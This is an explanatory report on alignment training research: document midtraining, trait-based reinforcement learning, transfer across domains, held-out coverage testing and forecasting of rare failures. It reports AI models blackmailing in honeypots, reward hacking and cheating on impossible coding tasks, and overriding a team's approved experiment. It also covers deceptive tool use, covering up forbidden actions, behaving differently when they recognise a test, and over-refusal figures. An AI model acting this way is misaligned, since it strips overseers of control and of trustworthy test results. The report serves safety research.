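All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior. Those that started out more aligned stayed more aligned throughout, on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and in the automated audit. They also showed more of the behavior Anthropic considers admirable, so they hadn't just learned to avoid doing anything wrong.

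The reinforcement learning in this test rewarded safe behavior, so the test is good evidence that documents and safety training work well together. It is weaker evidence about whether the effect of documents would last through long training on mathematics and code, where nothing rewards harmless behavior.

### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI tested document training followed by that kind of reinforcement learning, using documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. *Alignment Pretraining* created questions in which an AI chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action, and generated thousands of news articles, stories and other texts about each situation. When aligned documents made up about 1% of the pretraining data, 6.9-billion-parameter models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time instead of 45%. On questions that had no documents written about them, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Part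 of the benefit remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but *Alignment Pretraining* didn't test reinforcement learning or tasks with tools.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported experiments on a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one version trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (roughly 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

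The effect became weaker as the tests moved away from the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions from the same dataset.** The version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study.
- **Chat tests.** On all but two, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same.
- **Agent tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks.** No version was clearly better on average.

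Two of the chat tests were exceptions. The aligned documents led to better behavior in a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned documents led to better answers on a test of difficult decisions in fields such as health, law and engineering.

Both versions also matched or outperformed the version with no documents on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misalignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whichever action the AI in the text chooses. The documents could also have made the model better at recognizing tests, but OpenAI's researchers didn't measure this.

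### Whether the two results conflict

OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments differ in nearly everything except the amount of text:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the documents | Claude's constitution, discussions of it, and stories about AIs that follow it | AIs choosing aligned or misaligned actions in set situations |
| Amount | More than 300 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
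| Model | Base models for Claude | A model about the size of o4-mini |
| Later training | General chat data, then in one experiment reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training |
| Main tests | Honeypots, questions about the constitution, an automated audit | Multiple-choice questions, chat tests, agent tests |
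| Comparison | No documents | No documents, and documents about misaligned AIs |

OpenAI's documents, like Anthropic's, taught reasons as well as actions, since they explained why the AI rejected the alternative. An important difference may be that Anthropic's documents describe one character with a consistent set of principles, and that the model goes on to play that character. OpenAI used stories and articles about many AIs with invented names. Nobody has tested both kinds of document with the same model and the same later training.

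The results partly agree where the tests overlap most. Documents about aligned AIs reduced blackmail in both companies' experiments. OpenAI's extra comparison casts some doubt on whether the portrayal of aligned AIs was the reason, since documents about misaligned AIs didn't increase blackmail compared with having no documents. Anthropic's comparisons with models that skipped document training can't rule out a similar effect. Lowet and Kurzeja's handbook data partly addresses this, because it included stories about AIs and didn't make the models safer, but it didn't discuss misalignment.

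The difference in later training may explain more. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the later training in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

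When the charter and price later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put price first reduced that to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the model still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as strongly as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. When a Gemma model was trained on supervised examples that fit both motives, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points. When reinforcement learning without written reasoning replaced the supervised examples, the documents raised it by only 8 points. In versions with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

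*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports another limit. Models that learn reward hacking often begin to misbehave in other ways, and a system prompt that calls the hacking acceptable during training can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning taught it to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

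Documents did steer later learning when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model hadn't connected with it before. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than break an old one. This fits part of Anthropic's result, since the constitution was mostly new to the model. But Anthropic's stories apparently also changed expectations about AIs that the model already had, which suggests documents can sometimes break old associations too.

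These experiments suggest that documents help most when later training supports the same behavior or at least doesn't reward the opposite. Anthropic followed its documents with safety training and saw lasting gains, while OpenAI used no safety training and saw the differences fade. It is therefore unsafe to assume that documents alone will keep a model aligned through heavy training on other tasks. Baines and colleagues used an artificial setting and ran most experiments only once, so the size of the effect in a real training pipeline is uncertain.

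Of the two methods, advice data currently looks like the better one for a developer to try first. At Google DeepMind, document training improved results on most of the safety tests and often added to the gains from chat data. But the team spent many weeks without positive results and often saw severe losses of general ability. Its results improved after it started from a pretrained model instead of a finished one and wrote a fuller description of the traits that explained how to weigh them against each other. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that OpenAI has since had more success rewarding good traits directly.

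### When direct cases are the better choice

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic still consider it sensible to train on the exact inputs that cause a narrow problem, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to doing so for blackmail because they see it as a symptom of a broader failure, and removing it would also remove the best warning of that failure. They also found that demonstrations and principles worked best together.

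Training on direct examples works better against a known jailbreak than against jailbreaks in general. Lowet and Kurzeja first tried training on examples of blocked harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the result generalized poorly to jailbreaks outside the data, so they used the constitution instead.

Specific rules also need examples. The charter in the trading world had seven clauses, and Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning to show the model how to apply five of them. It learned those five almost perfectly, with or without documents. For the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. A smaller Gemma model gained less, with rates of 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

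Some decisions depend on facts that a model can't work out from good values. Anthropic supplements the constitution with guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, cybersecurity and tools, often to supply knowledge or context that Claude lacks by default. The health assistant, for example, can't deduce which medicines need a pharmacist's approval at a particular clinic, so it needs the clinic's rule and examples of applying it. But a question about who should get a scarce treatment has too many variations to cover each with examples, so the developers would do better to explain how to weigh the considerations.

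Data about principles can also have gaps. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote many examples of this. The model then asked for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the set contained too few questions that the model should just answer. The chat data also included no tool calls, and some versions became worse at using tools. Mixing the new data with ordinary fine-tuning data helped with both problems.

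The researchers now look for such patterns before training. A language model lists recurring features in batches of examples, and a second pass merges the lists. Another model then counts how often each feature appears in a larger sample. When the researchers removed training examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's claim, the share of Gemini's answers with such openings fell from 52% to 41%. Its score on the delusion test hardly changed, so they could not have found the habit from that score alone.

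Good results on the original honeypots also don't mean that the principles cover every case. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in Anthropic's test, although Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a later search for new failures. In one simulation, an AI research agent has ethical objections to an experiment its team has approved. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 2 of 20.

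Both models told the team what they had done, which is much better than secret sabotage, but they had still overridden a decision that wasn't theirs to make. Models from other companies did the same, so Anthropic's training on principles isn't the obvious cause. The researchers had also designed the scenario to find failures. Still, ethical reasoning can lead a model to the wrong action in cases like this, because concern about the harm and respect for the team's authority favor different actions. Developers who train on principles need examples of such conflicts in which the model raises its objection and then leaves the decision to the team.

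## Training good behavior in one domain and testing it in others

Anthropic's advice data improved Claude's behavior in agent tasks even though it contained only conversations. If training carries over that far, developers might be able to leave whole subjects out of their safety data. OpenAI tested this in 2026 by training models on good behavior in some domains and measuring it in others. The idea came from an earlier finding that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many other ways.

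### How narrow bad training spreads

Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment in 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code gave harmful advice and behaved deceptively in unrelated conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The model's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, fell by 0.35 out of 1, and its score on general questions about alignment fell further, by 0.46.

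Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training made models more misaligned on some test questions than on others. They could partly predict this pattern from the models' internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training. How far the effects of training spread therefore depends partly on what the model learned earlier, so a developer can't predict it from the dataset alone.

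*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misbehavior confined to one task. The same may not hold for good behavior, because a model that already behaves well has less room to improve than to get worse. If it does hold, training on narrow data could improve behavior broadly without special effort.

### How OpenAI trained beneficial traits

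Jagadeesh and colleagues crossed fifteen traits with twelve domains, which gives up to 180 combinations. The traits include truthfulness, openness to correction and shutdown, serious attention to risk when planning, and standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. The domains include health, law, engineering, mathematics, games and creative writing.

A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one domain. The researchers steered the model toward realistic situations with competing values, pressure or uncertain facts, where neither generic helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be a good answer. Each conversation came with a rubric listing what a good answer should do and which mistakes it should avoid.

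In one example, a director expecting a visit in 50 minutes wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter, which would take a firmware update. The rubric favors the least risky solution that works. If the answer involves an update, it should limit the update to a few robots that are charging, plan how to stop and undo it, and state the remaining risk.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard data made up the rest. The compute-matched baseline trained only on the standard data.

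The average score on new conversations about seven of the traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 alignment, safety and health tests built independently of the training data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model also did at least as well as the baseline in science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

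Trait training made the model harder to push into a harmful role, and it also seemed to limit how far the effects of bad training spread. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.31 on HealthBench, almost as much as the comparison model's, but by only 0.07 on the general alignment questions. However, the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance could come from long reinforcement learning of any kind.

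### Leaving domains out

With twelve domains in the training data, some of the tests were bound to cover familiar subjects. To separate transfer from overlap, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained versions with different domains in the 5%. They also trained one with a different reward:

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward favored | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests |
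| Health only | Beneficial behavior | Better on 17 of 19 non-health tests |
| Every domain except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental-health tests |
| Twelve domains | Generic helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on 10 tests |

The health-only version provides the clearest evidence of transfer. Its average gain was 11.3 points, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that this finding initially surprised them and partly inspired the wider project. They give exact scores for four of the non-health tests:

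| Non-health test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| General questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment (difference not significant) | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The coding result is the most striking because coding is so far from health. A model can't complete these tasks honestly, so it must either admit that or cheat. Training on medical conversations can reward a model for admitting that a claim has no support, which takes a similar kind of honesty. Training on all twelve domains gave a score of 0.364 on the coding tasks that neither the trained model nor the baseline refused, so the other eleven domains don't seem to have added much here, though even 0.400 is far from a perfect score.

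Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, training without health or science conversations. They report gains on health tests similar to those from the full trait data, but they chart only four of the tests and give no exact scores. The model trained on the full data improved on 9 of 10 health and mental-health tests, 7 of them significantly.

OpenAI removed health conversations only from the trait data. The standard data probably still included ordinary ones, since Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the health-only data as similar to their typical health data. The models may therefore have already known how to answer medical questions, and learned from the trait data only to apply a different standard to those answers. Developers who plan to skip a domain could see much weaker transfer if their model has had no training in it at all.

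### Changing only the reward

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same twelve-domain conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness and instruction following instead of the trait. This model didn't differ significantly from the baseline on any of ten tests, while rewarding the trait had significantly improved results on seven of them. Since both datasets covered the same inputs, covering an input does little unless the training signal also reinforces the right behavior on it.

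In one published example, a user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, asked only for some calm films to watch. The baseline model recommended five films and some rest. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and advised the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first, then suggested films. A developer could fill every row of the health assistant's gap table with conversations like this one and still teach the wrong behavior if training rewards giving patients exactly what they ask for.

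Supervised fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that sometimes blackmailed in the honeypot scenario and sometimes got confused about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the training answers removed both behaviors, but dropping those prompts did not. The content of the answers mattered more than whether the prompts were in the dataset. This fits the results from Anthropic's advice data, where nearly all the benefit depended on the final rewrite of the answers.

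The reward experiment doesn't show that the choice of conversations is unimportant. Testing that would require applying the trait reward to everyday conversations and comparing the result with training on the specially written dilemmas. The health-only version comes fairly close to this test, because its conversations resembled ordinary health data. Its results suggest that developers may be able to reuse existing conversations and write only new rubrics.

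### How far to trust the gains

Part of the improvement came from refusing more. Across the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests and the baseline 13.2%. Refusing is often appropriate on such tests, but it shows less about the model's judgment than a good answer would. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared scores on requests that neither model refused. The table shows six of the 20 tests:

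| Test | Refusals, baseline → trait-trained | Change in score when neither refused |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% → 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% → 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% → 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | 13.5% → 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | −0.003 |

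The average gain over all 20 tests was 0.110, which Jagadeesh and colleagues take as evidence that refusals don't explain the improvement. But seven of the tests measured the trained traits, and gains on those averaged about 0.20. Gains on the other 13 averaged about 0.06, and the gains on scheming and on deception in written reasoning disappeared. This comparison may be too strict, because it drops every request that only the trait-trained model refused, and the baseline may have handled those especially badly. The researchers published this breakdown only for the twelve-domain model, so refusals could also explain some of the health-only gains.

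Refusals can't explain the coding result, but another measurement casts some doubt on it. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used impossible coding tasks to test whether a monitor could detect misbehavior, the twelve-domain model misbehaved almost as often as the baseline (47.3% of cases versus 49.7%).

The gains were also smaller on realistic inputs. Sixteen of the 53 tests use data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37 tests. The 3.6-point gain is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

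Some tests may also be closer to the training data than they look. A deception test and a truthfulness rubric can both reward honesty, even if they differ in subject and format. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and see it as part of their hypothesis that a few general traits may drive much of what alignment tests measure. If they are right, developers can cover many situations by training those traits, but the experiment provides little evidence about decisions that depend on something else, such as which of two patients should get a scarce treatment.

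OpenAI chose the traits, generated the conversations, trained the models and built many of the tests, so the rubrics and the tests may share assumptions about what a good answer looks like. The health tests that use physicians' criteria are more independent. The published error bars reflect variation between test answers, not between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues repeated training runs and found that chance differences between them can be large.

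### Evidence from other researchers

The closest independent test is much smaller and uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, only to be helpful. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. The researchers then trained copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples.

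The safety examples for the broad versions covered many kinds of harm, while those for each narrow version covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers also removed examples that overlapped with a category they wanted to hold out, so the illegal-acts data, for instance, contained nothing that also counted as misinformation.

Even the worst narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model, so training on one kind of harm substantially protected against others. But leaving categories out still made the narrow models less safe than broad models trained on the same number of examples.

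Transfer was probably easier here than in most real projects, because the starting model had almost no safety training and requests for help with weapons or harassment call for much the same response. The safety test contained only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the narrow models also became more likely to refuse harmless ones.

The ethical principles behind the training answers also affected how well good behavior transferred. Del Pinal and colleagues had a language model revise the answers to fit one of four ethical outlooks. Virtue ethics produced the safest model when the training data was broad, but consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, did so when the data covered only harassment. The answers that work best on inputs the training data covers may therefore not work best on inputs it leaves out.

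Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* provides some evidence on how much variety developers need when they choose a training method. They had AI agents look for methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. The agents optimized each method on three to five tests. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents hadn't used. When the agents optimized for only one test, the improvement didn't generalize.

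Anthropic has found that models can still misbehave seriously after safety training. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now focuses on more immediate safety problems, partly because Anthropic increasingly needs to understand such behavior and predict how training will affect alignment.

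These incidents are consistent with OpenAI's results, because a model can gain nine points on average over many tests and still behave no better in a particular situation. The cyber exploits were actions on computer systems, and OpenAI's trait data didn't explicitly train good behavior with tools. In OpenAI's monitoring test of deceptive tool use, trait training reduced misbehavior from 91.3% to 67.8%, so the model was still deceptive most of the time.

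### Which domains a developer can leave out

Leaving a subject out of the training data is safer than leaving out a format, such as tool use. Training on OpenAI's health conversations improved results on questions about other subjects, but the model trained on all twelve domains still misbehaved often when it had tools. A developer with a limited budget could write trait data about a few dissimilar subjects and spend some of the savings on tasks with real tool calls.

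A subject is a good candidate to leave out of the safety fine-tuning data if the model already has ordinary training in it and the right behavior depends on a trait the model can learn from other subjects. For the health assistant, honesty about medicines could plausibly carry over to honesty about waiting times. Who may see a patient's records depends on the clinic's rules, so the data needs examples of that subject.

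Comparing a model with an untrained baseline shows whether any transfer occurred, but measuring how much safety is lost by leaving a subject out also requires a comparison with a model trained on that subject. In an invented example, an assistant gives unsafe answers to 20% of harmful requests about patient records before trait training. Training without any conversations about records lowers the rate to 12%, and including them lowers it to 5%. Transfer provides 8 of the 15 percentage points of improvement. That might be enough for requests about appointments, but probably not for patient records, where one failure could expose someone's medical history.

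A developer could find out with a few small training runs:

1. Write the rubrics first, and check that an agreeable but careless answer would score badly.
2. Train one version with the subject and one without it, using the same total amount of trait data, and test both on that subject.
3. Train a third version on the same conversations with the ordinary reward. If it does just as well, the trait rubrics aren't responsible for the gain.
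4. Count refusals of harmless requests, and compare the other scores on requests that none of the versions refused.
5. Repeat the two versions from step 2 with another random seed before dropping the subject, especially if the difference is only a few points.

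## Testing whether the coverage is enough

A few small training runs can show whether one subject is safe to leave out. Before release, developers need to know this for every slice on their map, and to estimate how often the model will fail in ways the map doesn't include.

### The test procedure

1. Before writing training data, set some slices aside. No training example may come from them, and nobody uses their results to adjust the data.
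2. Train a full version on all the other slices, and a compute-matched baseline with no safety data.
3. Train more versions that each leave out one further slice, with the same number of examples from other slices in its place.
4. Test every version on every slice for attack success, over-refusal and ability at ordinary tasks.

The held-out slices determine what the test measures. Suppose the health assistant trains on Swahili chat and on English questions that need the records tool. Holding out Swahili questions that need the tool shows whether it can combine a familiar language with a familiar format. Holding out all Swahili shows how it handles a new language. Holding out all tool use deliberately recreates the gap in Claude 4's data.

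Removing forty slices one at a time takes forty training runs, or eighty with a second random seed. Removing a whole language or format first takes fewer runs, because its slices need separate tests only if the results get worse.

These invented results for the Swahili records slice show why developers need all three measurements:

| Training data | Attack success | Over-refusal | Ordinary tasks completed |
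|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no safety data | 18% | 3% | 82% |
| All slices except this one | 9% | 21% | 80% |
| All slices | 4% | 5% | 81% |

Transfer from other slices accounts for more than half of the reduction in attack success on this slice. But over-refusal on the slice is four times as high without its own data as with it, so the slice most needs matched benign requests.

### Keeping variants of one prompt together

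A held-out test doesn't measure whether the coverage is enough if the training data contain close copies of its requests. The pipeline in *How I Aligned Your Model* can turn one original prompt into 660 harmful requests across 44 languages. If developers shuffled these requests and put a random fifth in the test set, the training set would contain more than 500 variants of a typical test request, and the model could pass by recognizing a template.

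The original prompts should be divided into training and test sets first, and each variant should then go in the same set as its original. MSafeTemp has 2,000 originals for training and 500 for testing. Translations and paraphrases of one prompt, turns of one conversation, and scenarios about one fictional company should also stay in one set.

The training and test sets can still be related after this split. Two originals may ask for nearly the same thing, and the same local organization can appear in both sets because each language has one pool of localized fillings. Developers can group originals by meaning before dividing them, and add a test set from another source. MSafeTemp uses HarmBench as that source. GPT-OSS-20B, tested without further training, refused 31.8% of the benign requests derived from HarmBench but 45.1% of those derived from the 500 test originals.

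### How many requests each slice needs

Suppose a model answers *n* independent harmful requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 300 requests, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. It can be approximated as 3/*n*.

| Upper bound | Requests per slice, with no failures | Total for forty slices |
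|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,360 |
| 1% | 299 | 11,960 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 119,800 |

At roughly 300 harmful requests per slice, forty slices need 12,000, and matching each with a benign request doubles the total. One failure in a slice raises the number needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. Developers should choose the number in advance, because if they keep adding requests until the bound looks good, they will pass unsafe models more often than the 95% confidence level implies.

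Testing more slices also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. A slice with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure. If all forty slices were that bad, about two would pass. To be 95% confident that all forty failure rates are below 1%, developers need 666 requests without a failure in each slice, or 26,640 in total.

The calculation also requires independent requests, and variants of one prompt aren't independent. If 300 requests come from 20 originals with 15 variants each, and all variants of an original always give the same result, the test has only 20 independent trials and the upper bound is 14% instead of 1%. MSafeTemp's variants often gave different results, so the right bound would be between 1% and 14%. Using 300 different originals avoids the problem.

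Mistakes by the judge model also weaken the bound. If the judge misses a fifth of unsafe answers, a 1% bound on the detected failure rate becomes a 1.25% bound on the true rate.

Comparing two versions of a model can take more requests than checking one. Developers need about 380 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9% and 4% in the invented table, and about 6,700 per version to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 4%. Neither figure accounts for chance differences between training runs, which developers can measure only by repeating the training.

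### How an average can hide a bad slice

An average failure rate can hide a slice that fails often. If 39 slices have a failure rate of 0.5% and one has a rate of 40%, the average is 1.5%. Weighting the average by traffic can hide the bad slice even more. If that slice receives one request in a thousand, it raises the weighted average only from 0.50% to 0.54%. A random sample of 12,000 requests from that traffic would contain about 12 from the bad slice.

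Olmo-3-7B's improved average after training on MSafeTemp hid its decline in Amharic in the same way.

Reporting the worst slice beside the average helps, but the worst of forty results is partly due to chance. If every slice had a true failure rate of 1%, the worst of forty tests with 300 requests each would typically show about seven failures, or 2.3%. Developers should retest the worst slice on fresh requests before they spend money on data for it.

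### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Tests by slice cover only the inputs that somebody thought to list. To estimate how much is missing, developers can log failures from open-ended use, sort them into types and count the types that occur only once. If the log has 200 failures and 30 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 30/200, or 15%, by the Good–Turing estimate.

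If you take one failure out of the log at random, there is a 30 in 200 chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 199. Someone who had seen only those 199 would have been surprised by a failure of that type.

The 15% is a share of failures, not of requests, so if the model fails on 2% of requests, about 0.3% of requests will produce a new type of failure. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the unseen types could be trivial or include the worst ones.

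Good–Turing assumes that each failure is an independent draw from a mix that doesn't change, and that testers sort failures into types consistently. If testers use finer types, more types will occur only once, which raises the estimate even though the model is the same.

Adversaries break the first assumption because they choose their inputs. Suppose red-teamers repeat attacks that already work and add 100 more failures of common types to the log. The estimate falls to 30/300, or 10%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. After release, attackers look for whatever still works and share it, so a type that was absent from the log can become common within days. The estimate is therefore most useful when computed from a random sample of ordinary conversations, with red-team results logged separately.

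### Forecasting rare failures

A failure that happens once in a million requests will probably not appear in any log before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues showed that developers can sometimes forecast such failures from a test in which every answer looked safe.

A request that gets a safe answer today may still have a small chance of getting an unsafe one. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance, *p*, by sampling many answers to the same request or by reading the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. They converted *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest requests, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

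An invented example with two points instead of ten shows how this works. The first two rows are measurements from a test of 1,000 requests, and the last two are forecasts:

| Riskiest request in every | Chance of an unsafe answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p* by two thirds, where *p* is the failure probability of the request most likely to fail. A test of 1,000 requests would probably show no failures, but someone who sends 100,000 similar requests should expect to find one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

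In experiments on Claude models from 2024, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to certify that a risk is below 1%. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test it on attackers who adapt to the model, or on deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test.

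OpenAI has since tried forecasting rates of misbehavior from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders counted how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred, and the researchers compared these rates with the rates after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

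When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change, largely because many rates barely moved.

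The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a type of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as simulated tools that behaved differently from the real ones. If the simulated environment had matched the real one exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

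Replaying old chats can't test how the health assistant uses a records tool that no earlier version had, so someone still has to write tests for slices like that.

### Why one alignment score can't replace the others

Running every test on every slice is expensive, but a single alignment test is probably a poor substitute for the rest. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests and found an average rank correlation between tests of 0.107. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated.

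Shuffled scores gave average correlations between −0.019 and 0.029, so the tests do have something in common. Jagadeesh and colleagues emphasize this because it supports their hypothesis about general traits. But the correlation is small, which matters more to a developer who wants to drop tests, because a model that ranks first for honesty could easily rank near the bottom for reward hacking.

Scores on some tests are closely correlated. OpenAI's combined score for beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with a factuality test and 0.84 with DeceptionBench, a public test of deception, though its average correlation across all the alignment tests was only 0.25. A developer could use one test from a closely correlated group for frequent checks and run the others before release.

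The tests may be less independent than the low average correlation suggests, because noisy scores and scores near the maximum also lower correlations. Different models also vary in more than their safety data. Before dropping a test, developers should check whether its scores rise and fall with those of the remaining tests across their own training runs.

### When the model recognizes the test

All the figures so far rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, makes this doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that allow people to oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs of one such test, a pre-release version of Claude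 Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a narrower measurement, in which Anthropic looked for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated a situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. Anthropic found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the influence made the model look safer, or by how much.

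One way to test coverage is to change only what the model believes about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

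If the effect is real, a developer whose tests all resembled the version with the extra line would measure about 7%, and ten times as many runs would only make that wrong estimate more precise. Similarly, 300 requests with no failures put an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs that the model processes in the same way as those 300.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. Tests can also miss serious problems for unknown reasons. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic's automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment in a version of a model that readily joined a simulated cyberattack.

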